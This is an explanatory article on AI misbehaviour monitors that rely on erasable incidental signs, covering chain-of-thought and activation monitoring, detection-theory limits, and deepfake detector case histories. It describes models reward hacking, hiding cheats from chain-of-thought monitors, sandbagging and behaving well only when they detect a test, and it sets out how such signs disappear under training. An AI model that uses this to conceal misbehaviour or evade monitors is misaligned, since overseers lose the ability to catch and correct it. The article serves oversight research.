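# Detecting AI misbehaviour from incidental signs that a model could learn to erase

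## What incidental signs are and which monitors use them

In early deepfakes, videos in which a neural network had replaced one person's face with another's, people did not blink. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) attributes this to the training photographs, few of which showed people with closed eyes, and presents a detector that looks for missing blinks. The fakes did not need this flaw to be convincing, so training a *generator* (a model that produces images, video, sound or text) on better data could remove it without making the fakes less convincing.

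A *monitor* is a system that reads a model's actions, text or internal activity and flags suspected misbehaviour, such as lying to a user or cheating on a programming task. Many monitors depend on incidental signs, which are features that happen to accompany misbehaviour in present-day models, such as a turn of phrase or a candid line in the model's written reasoning. Some of these signs may not survive training that favours their absence. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) concluded that oversight today rests on "contingent properties" of AI systems and that many of them will probably erode.

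An *incidental sign* is an observable feature that accompanies misbehaviour or forgery but is not needed for it to succeed. A *necessary trace* is one that nobody can remove without making the misbehaviour fail or become much harder. If a shoplifter keeps glancing up at the cameras, the glancing is an incidental sign, since a calmer thief could steal just as much. The gap on the shelf is a necessary trace, because the sure way to avoid it is not to take the goods.

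Most real signs lie somewhere between the two. A thief's heavy coat attracts attention in July, but without it the thief would carry less out of the shop. Where a sign lies depends on how much success the model would lose, or how much extra effort it would need, if it removed the sign. These amounts can change, since a more skilful thief may not need the coat.

How hard a sign is to erase matters because of *optimisation pressure*, which here means any process in training or selection that favours models that show the sign less. Developers apply this pressure on purpose when they penalise a model whenever a monitor flags it. It can also build up by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of developers who use a monitor only to find and repair loopholes in their training tasks. Over many training runs, even that might favour models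 whose reasoning the monitor does not catch. For this reason, some researchers keep a *held-out monitor*, whose verdicts they never use as a training signal.

### How a model comes to write down its reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the network predicts each next token in a huge body of mostly human writing, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

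Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, or reasoning text, before they act or answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the result. Korbak and colleagues point out that nobody then judges the reasoning itself, so it changes only insofar as it helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer. The reasoning can therefore include things that training would punish in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares it to private thought, which nobody punishes. Older chat models could also "think step by step" on request, but that reasoning had to look as helpful and harmless as any other output. Monitors can therefore find openly stated plans partly because developers chose to reward only the result, and developers could change that choice.

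Beneath the text lie the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes text. The network consists of layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers per token into another. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as lying, from those lists. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives every activation *a* a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

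score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here σ is the squeezing function. Researchers fit the weights to examples they have already labelled, say as honest or dishonest, and leave the language model unchanged.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector scores seven transcripts for suspicion. The three bad ones get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four innocent ones get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Flagging everything above 0.5 catches two of the three bad transcripts, a *true positive rate* of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the four innocent ones, a *false positive rate* of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 33%.

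AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random innocent one. The seven transcripts make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a bad case and an innocent one. The bad case at 0.9 scores above all four innocent ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score above three, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

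A detector can have a good AUROC and still be unusable. If a company screens a million conversations a day at a false positive rate of 1%, it has to investigate up to 10,000 false alarms daily, so it matters more how many bad cases the detector catches at very strict thresholds. Some researchers therefore report other figures alongside AUROC. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a forum post that compares ways of reading chains of thought, also gives the true positive rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, that is 0.67 × 0.75, or about 0.5.

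These figures depend on both the detector and the model. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence it has. OpenAI stresses that monitorability improves both when the monitor is more capable and when the model's reasoning is easier to follow.

### Three families of monitor

Some misbehaviour is evident from the action itself. If a model deletes a company's database, the deletion is both the harm and the evidence of it, so training could not remove the evidence and leave the harm. Taylor calls monitoring of actions alone a floor for oversight, useful where harmful actions are plainly incriminating. But harmful actions are often ambiguous. A subtle bug in a program may be sabotage or a slip, and a false answer may be a lie or an honest mistake. To tell which, a monitor needs further evidence, which incidental signs can provide.

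Monitors that use verbal tells check the answers users see for signs such as an evasive tone or an odd reply to a later question. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed detecting lies by asking the model questions unrelated to the lie. This approach is practical because it works even when the investigator cannot inspect the model's internals. Its weakness is that a lie doesn't need evasiveness or odd replies to be believed. Ordinary training for smooth, confident answers might unintentionally remove these tells.

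A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a second language model, also reads the reasoning of the model it watches. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one advanced AI agent to watch another in this way as typical. The monitor looks for plans and motives, which current models often state explicitly. Korbak and colleagues quote lines such as "Let's hack" from models exploiting flaws in their reward. In almost every setting that OpenAI tested, a monitor with access to the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. But a simple cheat works just as well if the model doesn't write the line announcing it, so in that case the line is an incidental sign.

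Activation monitors apply probes, or more elaborate tools, to the network's internal numbers to look for a pattern that might distinguish deceit even when the text shows no sign of it. According to Taylor, linear probes are starting to appear in some commercial uses, while the more advanced methods remain experimental.

There is a decent argument that lying must leave some trace in a model's activations, because a model that lies knowingly has to represent the truth as well as the lie. But a probe learns whatever separated the honest and dishonest examples in its training set, which could be deceit itself or a tone or topic that the dishonest examples happened to share. Even a probe that does track deceit detects one particular pattern of activations, and a differently trained network might use a different pattern when it lies. AISI's *Interpretability*, a page of its research agenda, treats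 how to argue that a lie detector developed on current models will work on future ones as an open problem.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much each source of evidence adds. It reports on open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) that received misleading hints with their questions. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a monitor reading only the answer would have missed it. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint swayed the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, and only reading the activations could have helped. Following a bad hint is mild misbehaviour, so these percentages may not apply to sabotage or deliberate lies.

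### Necessity and propensity

Reasoning text is the hardest of these signs to classify. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might think out loud. The first is necessity, which applies when a task is too hard for the model to complete without writing its reasoning down. The second is propensity, which applies when the model could manage without the text but tends to write it anyway. Reasoning text is a necessary trace in the first case but an incidental sign if only propensity applies, because training could easily change the habit.

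The argument that models must write out long calculations rests on the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce one token, a Transformer passes numbers through its layers once, from bottom to top. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information moves upwards and forwards through the text. It can return to the bottom layer only as a token, which the top layer produces and the bottom layer takes in on the next pass. Suppose, to simplify, that a calculation takes 500 steps, each dependent on the one before, and that a model with 50 layers can do one step per layer. The model needs ten passes, and it has to carry the intermediate results from one pass to the next through the text. Similarly, a person may be able to multiply two-digit numbers mentally but need paper for ten-digit ones.

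*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between two points where a human could read what it is doing. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper limit is 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The limit is thus only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. In designs that pass raw activations instead of tokens from one reasoning step to the next, the limit would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

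So far developers seem to have stayed on the safer side of that line. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar measure has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. It also cites OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's present frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But depth only caps the reasoning a model can do without text, and models can get better at using the depth they have. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without text as pretraining improves, which leaves fewer tasks where they need it.

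If a model needs to reason in text to complete a task, information must pass through that text, but a person may not be able to read it. Readability comes from pretraining on human language, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much heavier reinforcement learning could weaken it. Korbak and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the revealing reasoning seen so far comes from necessity and how much from a propensity to reason in text, or whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

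Chain-of-thought monitoring can also fail when the task needs written reasoning but the misbehaviour does not. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cheats on a programming task. The model may need a long chain of thought to discover that it cannot solve the problem honestly, but no reasoning to decide to hard-code the answers that the tests expect. The cheating is harder to spot when a leaning towards it influences the whole chain of thought but no passage discusses it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues expect the text to reveal the cheat only when it is so intricate that it takes many consecutive steps of planning.

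They tested part of this on harmless material. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, diagnosed thyroid patients, and the researchers kept only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without a chain of thought. They had the model diagnose each patient many times, both with the full record and with one fact deleted, and compared how often it was right. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. When the researchers held the reasoning fixed and added the fact only at the end, its effect fell to roughly 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore run through the written reasoning, but a monitor could read all of that reasoning without detecting it.

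## What detection theory says about signs that can be erased

A monitor can miss misbehaviour because it interprets the evidence badly, in which case a better monitor would help. But if the evidence looks the same whether or not the model misbehaved, no monitor can tell the difference. Statisticians have a standard measure of how similar the evidence is in the two cases, and it sets a limit on how accurate any possible detector can be.

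### Total variation distance

*Total variation distance* (TV) measures how different bad and innocent cases look to a detector. Take any set of possible observations, such as all evasive replies, and compare how often bad cases and innocent cases fall into it. TV is the largest gap that any such set can show. If an innocent case falls into the set A with probability P(A), and a bad case with probability Q(A), then

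TV = the largest value of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets A

TV is 0 if bad and innocent cases look exactly alike, and 1 if no observation can come from both. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *Modern Mathematical Statistics*, give an example with three possible observations. For a monitor that sees only the tone of a reply, their numbers would look like this:

| Tone of reply | Innocent cases | Bad cases |
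|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 10% | 30% |
| Neutral | 60% | 60% |
| Candid | 30% | 10% |

The largest gap is 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2. A monitor that flags only evasive replies has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate (the share of bad cases it misses) of 70%, which add up to 80%. If it also flags neutral replies, the rates are 70% and 10%, and the sum is still 80%. No rule can achieve a lower sum. In general, the smallest possible sum of the false positive and false negative rates is 1 − TV.

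Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves in a few lines that a detector's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P, the distribution of observations in innocent cases, and Q, the distribution in bad cases. Any detector flags some set A of observations. Its false positive rate is P(A) and its false negative rate is 1 − Q(A), so the two add up to 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)). By definition, Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed TV, which gives the bound. A detector reaches this limit if it flags exactly the observations that are more common in bad cases than in innocent ones.

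### The limit on AUROC

Rearranged, the result means that a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

They were studying detectors of machine-written text, but the bound holds for any two kinds of case. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold loosens. This curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then runs flat. The part of the unit square above that line is a triangle whose two short sides have length 1 − TV, so AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same as the formula above.

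| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most bad cases caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

At a TV of 0.5, the best AUROC is still fairly high, but a monitor that must keep false alarms rare would miss about half of the bad cases. These figures are best-case limits that even the best detector does not always reach. In the three-tone example, the formula gives a maximum AUROC of 0.68, but the best possible monitor gets 0.66 (counting ties as half).

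The analysis so far has assumed that all innocent cases come from a single source, which favours the detector. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) considers universities that screen essays for machine-written text, where every honest student writes differently. Suppose that for 10% of students the TV distance between their own writing and the machine's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must then flag at least 75% of the essays those students write, and so at least 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university instead limits each student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. A misbehaviour monitor would face the same trade-off wherever some innocent work resembles misbehaviour, as authorised security testing does.

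### When a detector does worse than it could

The bound works in only one direction. If a detector separates bad cases from innocent ones, the two must differ, but Garland points out that a failure to separate them proves very little, because the detector may simply be bad.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how large this shortfall can be. In the test, a user asked an assistant for one of their own personal details, and in the bad cases the assistant gave another customer's detail instead. Xu could set TV exactly. At a TV of 0, the right and leaked details came from the same pool of plausible values, so no monitor could beat chance from a single transcript, and all nine language models tested as monitors performed at chance. At a TV of 1, the leaked detail was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in answer to a question about a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every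 case, but the nine monitors averaged only 60.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Telling the monitors to check whether the value suited the question raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

When a monitor performs worse on a newer model, the sign may have disappeared, or the monitor may be looking for the wrong thing. Better instructions can fix only the second problem. The task was artificial and some of the monitors were fairly old models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the best current models.

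### Many transcripts instead of one

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, objected that Sadasivan and colleagues had assumed that a detector sees only one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the TV for a single text is above 0, the TV for a collection of independent texts approaches 1 as the collection grows, and the best detector becomes nearly perfect. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the TV roughly quadruples that number. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

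Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of bad transcripts and 5% of innocent ones. Its TV is 0.05, and a monitor that relied on it alone would have an AUROC of only 0.525. If 1% of all transcripts are bad, finding the phrase in one raises the chance that it is bad from 1% to about 2%, which would hardly justify intervening. But over 500 transcripts, a model that always misbehaves would use the phrase in about 50, and an innocent model in about 25. Chance would usually shift these counts by no more than five to seven. An auditor who flagged any model that used the phrase in 37 or more transcripts would wrongly accuse little more than 1% of innocent models and miss about 2% of bad ones.

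Chakraborty and colleagues show, however, that the detector needs more texts if they depend on one another, so 500 transcripts of nearly the same task may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. The example also assumes that the model misbehaves every time. If it misbehaves in only 1% of its transcripts, the expected count over 500 of them rises from 25 to 25.25, which no auditor would notice. The difference per transcript is a hundred times smaller, so the audit would need about 10,000 times as many transcripts, or five million. A large developer might have that many, but they would have to be comparable, and the auditor would have to know the innocent rate of 5% very precisely.

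A monitor that must stop a single act gains much less from large numbers of sessions than an audit does. If an agent is about to transfer money, the monitor has to decide on the evidence of that session, before the next 499 have taken place. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of bad cases and 95% of innocent ones. If 1% of cases are bad, only about 16% of its flags are correct. An audit can accumulate weak evidence about a model over time, and the result can lead to the model being withdrawn or investigated further. This is useful if the harms are small and frequent, but less so if the main concern is preventing the first serious one.

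Schnell adds that the overlap between two kinds of case depends on the evidence available to the detector, so an investigator can sometimes change the limit by collecting different evidence. The investigator can ask follow-up questions, for example, or run the same request again under changed conditions. Xu gave monitors a second run, in which other customers' data had been altered, and a rule for comparing the two answers. Their accuracy reached 90%, while monitors that had to imagine the second run stayed at chance.

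### Which misbehaviour has to leave a difference

Sadasivan, Chakraborty and their colleagues wrote about machine-written text. What follows for misbehaviour is reasoning from the theorem, and not an experimental result.

If a monitor reads only the reasoning text, and the misbehaviour succeeds equally well whatever the model writes, then the text is an incidental sign. Enough optimisation pressure can make the reasoning in bad cases look the same as the reasoning in innocent ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is then 0, and no monitor reading only that text can do better than guessing.

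A necessary trace is different because TV is the largest gap in probability over all sets of observations, so a single reliable difference is enough to keep it high. Suppose that stealing a company's data always requires sending a file outside its network, and that 2% of honest sessions also do this. TV is then at least 0.98 for a monitor that watches the network, however innocent the model's reasoning looks. If 60% of honest sessions send files out, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.40. A necessary trace is therefore useful only if honest work seldom leaves it.

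Written reasoning can fail in just this way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, treat misbehaviour as a property of the model's final output. They compare the best monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with the best one that sees only the prompt, and prove that

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2I)

where I is the amount of information that the reasoning adds about whether the output misbehaves. They also split the information that the reasoning carries about the output into two parts. One part concerns the misbehaviour and the other concerns everything else. When a model needs its chain of thought to solve a problem, the total has to be above 0, but all of it may belong to the second part. This fits the thyroid diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. They tested only harmless behaviours, in models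 with at most 31 billion weights, so it remains open how often dangerous plans would go unmentioned in the same way.

Relying on visible effects is hardest to justify when the harm comes late. Suppose a coding agent plants a flaw for someone to exploit next year. The break-in will be obvious, but the monitor has to decide today whether to approve the code, so the limit on detection depends on what it can see today. The flaw is already in the code because the plan fails without it. If honest agents leave a comparable flaw in 5% of their submissions, the TV between sabotaged and ordinary code is at least 0.95. That figure assumes a reviewer who can recognise the flaw, though, and Xu's results suggest that real monitors may detect much less than the evidence allows.

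Ambiguous effects, such as a bug that could be sabotage or a mistake, raise a different problem, because their usefulness as evidence depends on what the monitor is for. A reviewer who sends back all flawed code doesn't need to know whether a bug was deliberate, but a company deciding whether to keep using the model does, and it can't determine that from one flawed submission. A similar problem arises with *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs worse than it could. A single wrong answer looks the same whether the model is holding back or doesn't know, so Xu counts sandbagging among the properties that only a comparison between runs can establish. In these cases the investigator again needs audits, and the number of transcripts they require.

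The monitor must also check the part of the reply that contains the trace. In another of Xu's tests, monitors compared two runs of the same request. When they compared only the detail the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of the leaks in that detail but 1.4% of the leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, since clean replies also vary from run to run.

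### Goodhart's law and five ways to lose a sign

TV describes bad and innocent cases at one moment, while Goodhart's law concerns what happens once people start to act on a detector's verdicts. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

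*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so choosing by the measure partly rewards luck or irrelevant qualities. In the extremal kind, strong pressure pushes a system into unfamiliar conditions where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Good answers may tend to be long because they are informative, but rewarding length produces long answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, the system being measured manipulates the measure. Incidental signs are vulnerable to the causal kind from the start, because removing a phrase that accompanies cheating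 may not remove the cheating.

The severity of Goodhart's law depends on how the goal and the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the real goal and ξ the discrepancy. For a monitor, M could be how clean a model looks, G how well it behaves, and ξ everything else that makes it look clean, including any ability to avoid showing the sign. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the law is very weak. If very large values of ξ are more common than very large values of G, then among the cleanest-looking models, those that look even cleaner tend to behave worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which very large values of G are more common and choosing by the measure continues to help. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't prove that training against a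 monitor must backfire, because the outcome depends on whether hiding the sign is easier than behaving well, which has to be measured.

A sign can disappear by five routes:

- As a by-product of better models, when developers fix a flaw for other reasons and the sign goes with it, as missing blinks would with better training photographs.
- By direct training, when developers penalise a model each time a monitor flags it.
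- By selection between versions, when developers train several and release the one that a monitor flags least.
- By copying from earlier models' data, when a new model learns from text by an older one that had already stopped showing the sign.
- By a model's own choice at run time, when it suspects that someone is watching and leaves the sign out on that occasion.

Leaving a monitor out of training prevents developers from training a model directly against it. It prevents selection against the monitor only if developers also ignore its results when they choose which version to release, which would be hard for a company that has just seen a bad result. Even if developers never use the results, ordinary improvement, copied data or the model's own choice can remove the sign the monitor relies on.

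There is some evidence that the signs of machine-written text fade as a by-product of models improving. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the total variation distance (TV) between human web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. There are too many possible texts to estimate the TV directly, so they first replaced each token with one of five group labels. The estimated TV fell with each larger model. Such coarse labels can hide differences, so the true TV may have been much higher and may have fallen less. It is also doubtful how far the result applies to misbehaviour, because pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, whereas nothing in ordinary training rewards it for making dishonest reasoning look like honest reasoning.

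A choice at run time is the hardest of the five to deal with by collecting more transcripts. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument requires a TV above 0, however small. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Its test results have the same distribution as those of a well-behaved model, so TV is exactly 0 and five million test transcripts are no more use than one for telling the two apart. Santos-Grueiro trained a small example, based on Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less dependably when the same purpose was only implied. Because Santos-Grueiro trained this behaviour in deliberately, the experiment shows that it is possible, but not how likely it is to arise by itself. Santos-Grueiro argues that telling such models apart would take evidence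 beyond their inputs and outputs, such as their internal activity.

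## Case histories from forged faces and images

Researchers began publishing ways to spot deepfakes in 2018, long enough ago to see what happened to the signs they relied on. Developers train image generators to match real photographs, which tends to reduce any flaw the training can detect, but the signs disappeared at very different speeds. Missing blinks stopped being reliable within a year, while researchers trusted a missing pulse for about five years.

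### Missing blinks

The training photographs show few closed eyes because photographs rarely catch a blink, and people rarely put the ones that do online. Li and colleagues estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink. Real people blink about 17 times a minute at rest and 26 in conversation.

The detector finds the face in each frame, turns and scales it to a standard position so that head movements don't matter, and cuts out the area around each eye. A neural network then estimates the probability that the eye is closed. It also uses information from earlier frames, which helps when a frame is ambiguous. For example, if the person has just blinked, the eye is probably open in the next few frames. The detector counts a blink when the probability rises above 0.5 for fewer than seven frames (less than a quarter of a second).

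The published paper reports an AUROC of 0.99, but this measures how well the detector tells closed eyes from open ones. To test it on forgeries, Li and colleagues collected 49 videos, mainly interviews and presentations, and made a deepfake from each. The detector found an average of 34.1 blinks a minute in the originals and 3.4 in the fakes, and every fake fell below a cut-off of 10 a minute.

They did not report how many real videos also fell below the cut-off. The clips averaged about ten seconds, and a ten-second clip falls below the cut-off if the person blinks fewer than two times. If blinks came at random, this would happen in about 23% of such clips for someone who blinks 17 times a minute, a very high false positive rate. For people who blinked as often as those in the test videos, it would happen in only about 2%. According to the Daily Dot, Lyu later gave a detection rate of 95%,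 but that figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

In a June 2018 press release from the University at Albany, the team described blinking as a relatively easy cue for sophisticated forgers to deal with. Lyu explained in *Detecting ‘Deepfake’ Videos in the Blink of an Eye* that training on video, or on photographs of closed eyes, would be enough to overcome it. A few weeks after the draft paper went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to deepfakes that blinked more normally, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018). In a 2019 article reprinted by The Good Men Project, Lyu wrote that the latest generation of deepfakes had adapted. The University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023) describes mismatched blinking as another flaw that generators have since fixed.

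So the sign lasted between a few weeks and a year. It disappeared mainly as a by-product of better training data, since a face that blinks is more convincing even when nobody is checking for blinks. The timing suggests that some forgers were also responding to the paper. But the emails show only that blinking fakes existed by then, not how common they were or whether their makers had read the draft.

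### Too much fine detail

A Fourier spectrum describes an image as a sum of wavy stripes, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Broad stripes, which have low frequencies, make up the overall shapes, while narrow, high-frequency stripes make up edges and textures such as hair. The spectrum shows the strength of the stripes at each width. In photographs, the strength falls as the stripes get narrower.

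Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, found that in generated images the strength hardly fell at the narrowest widths. They described the top quarter of the frequencies with a simple curve:

strength ≈ b₁ × (k / 0.75)^b₂

Here k is the frequency as a share of the highest one in the image, b₁ is the strength at the start of the range, and b₂ describes how fast the strength falls. In photographs, b₂ was at first about −4, so stripes with a 20% higher frequency were only about half as strong. For most of the generators, b₂ was closer to zero than −1, so the same increase in frequency left more than 83% of the strength.

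Their detector used only b₁ and b₂. It compared each new image with the five most similar labelled examples and assigned the majority label. On uncompressed images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it was right 99.2% of the time. It needed very little training material, with just eight examples for one generator.

Ordinary file compression weakened the detector because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Saving the images at 95% quality, a common default, reduced accuracy to 94.4%, and saving them at 85% reduced it to 83.9%. The detector might therefore have performed poorly on pictures from social media even before anyone changed a generator.

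*A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung, 2021) reports that several research groups nevertheless thought the difference was intrinsic to the networks. One group had found it in several kinds of generator and concluded that it did not depend on the architecture. Another had argued that the networks' filters make it hard for them to learn high frequencies. If these groups had been right, the excess detail would have been close to a necessary trace, at least for that family of networks.

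Most of these generators were GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which a generator network that makes images trains against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell them from photographs. To make an image, the generator starts with a small grid of numbers and doubles its size several times. Many designs did this by putting zeros between the existing numbers and leaving the next layer to fill the gaps. The zeros create a spurious copy, at the finest scales, of the image's broad patterns, and the network then has to smooth this copy away.

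Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, found that the excess detail remained even after training against a discriminator, which is itself a forgery detector. A simple classifier that saw only the spectrum could tell photographs from faces made by StyleGAN2, the leading generator of the time, with about 98% accuracy. Improving the images did not necessarily make them harder to detect. When Jung and Keuper modified the last layers of two small GANs as another team had recommended, image quality improved by the standard measure, but their scores imply that the simple classifier's accuracy rose from about 83% to 92% for one GAN and from 86% to 98% for the other.

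Adding a second discriminator that received only the spectrum helped. It had just 47 parameters for images of 64 by 64 pixels. Generators trained against it produced more realistic spectra without losing image quality, which made their images harder to detect from the spectrum. An earlier method had penalised each image for departing from the average spectrum of real photographs. But the spectra of real photographs vary a good deal, so a collection of images that all have the average spectrum still doesn't look like a collection of photographs.

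Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed the difference without training against it. They changed only the last enlargement step in three GANs, filling the gaps with copies or averages of neighbouring values instead of zeros. The excess detail disappeared in 22 of the 24 versions they built this way, and image quality stayed about the same. All 15 versions that used zeros still had the excess detail. A detector designed by Dzanic and colleagues, trained on images from the original GANs, failed to recognise the new images as fake.

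The researchers judged these spectra by eye, and the images were small faces from fairly simple GANs. But one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is intrinsic, and this one came within about two years of the 99.2% result. One laboratory removed the sign by direct training and the other by a small change of design. Neither experiment shows that the generators in everyday use had lost it by then.

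The spectrum case also qualifies the idea that signs fade as models improve. For years, generators were trained to fool an ordinary discriminator, and the excess detail survived because that discriminator did not detect it. Much of the difference disappeared once a network that could detect it was added to the training.

### A missing pulse

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin changes colour slightly. People don't see the change, but an ordinary camera can record it. Deepfake detectors such as FakeCatcher, from 2020, look for these changes. FakeCatcher measures them in three regions of the face and passes a map of the measurements to a neural network. The reasoning was that nobody had designed deepfake generators to model blood flow, so the colour changes would get lost when a generator redrew the face.

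These detectors gave promising results, but some may not have been detecting a pulse. FakeCatcher's developers found that colour changes of 4.68 to 15 cycles a second, which is faster than any resting heart beats, separated real videos from fakes better than changes in the range of a human pulse. The detector may have been picking up noise or traces of the editing instead.

In 2025, researchers in Berlin tested the assumption behind the method. They filmed twelve people in a studio, some wearing heart sensors, and swapped faces between the videos to make 858 deepfakes. They made another 32 with DeepFaceLive, an open-source tool. To read the pulse, they aligned the face in every frame and averaged its colour changes over ten-second stretches. They kept only changes at 42 to 180 beats a minute and subtracted any rhythm that also appeared in the background, such as flicker from the camera.

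The deepfakes contained a pulse signal, though it was weaker than in genuine videos. It came from the driving video, the real recording whose expressions and head movements a deepfake copies. In genuine videos, the heart rate measured from the video differed from the sensor reading by 1.80 beats a minute on average. In the deepfakes, it differed from the heart rate of the person in the driving video by 1.85 beats a minute for the first set and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive.

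The researchers also found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from KoDF, a public collection released in 2021, so some deepfakes probably showed a pulse for years before anyone noticed. Many earlier studies had used poor-quality videos, in which the colour changes are hard to measure. In FaceForensics++, an older and very noisy collection, the match between fakes and driving videos ranged from very close to none at all.

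Researchers believed for about five years that deepfakes show no pulse, though this was perhaps true of good deepfakes for a much shorter time. Forgers had little reason to copy a pulse, which viewers can't see, but a generator that reproduces the face in a driving video faithfully enough copies the pulse as a by-product. This explanation covers only fakes made from a driving video. A face that a network generates from a written description has no recording to inherit a heartbeat from, and the Berlin experiments don't settle whether such faces show one.

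The Berlin researchers now propose checking the pattern of blood flow across the face, which follows the anatomy. A deepfake may reproduce the overall rhythm but not this pattern. In a preliminary test on part of their data, a network using maps of local blood flow reached an AUROC of 0.874. The researchers expect that forgers may try to imitate the pattern. A convincing fake doesn't need a correct pattern of blood flow, just as it didn't need a pulse, so this sign could also become unreliable.

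### Detectors that find their own signs

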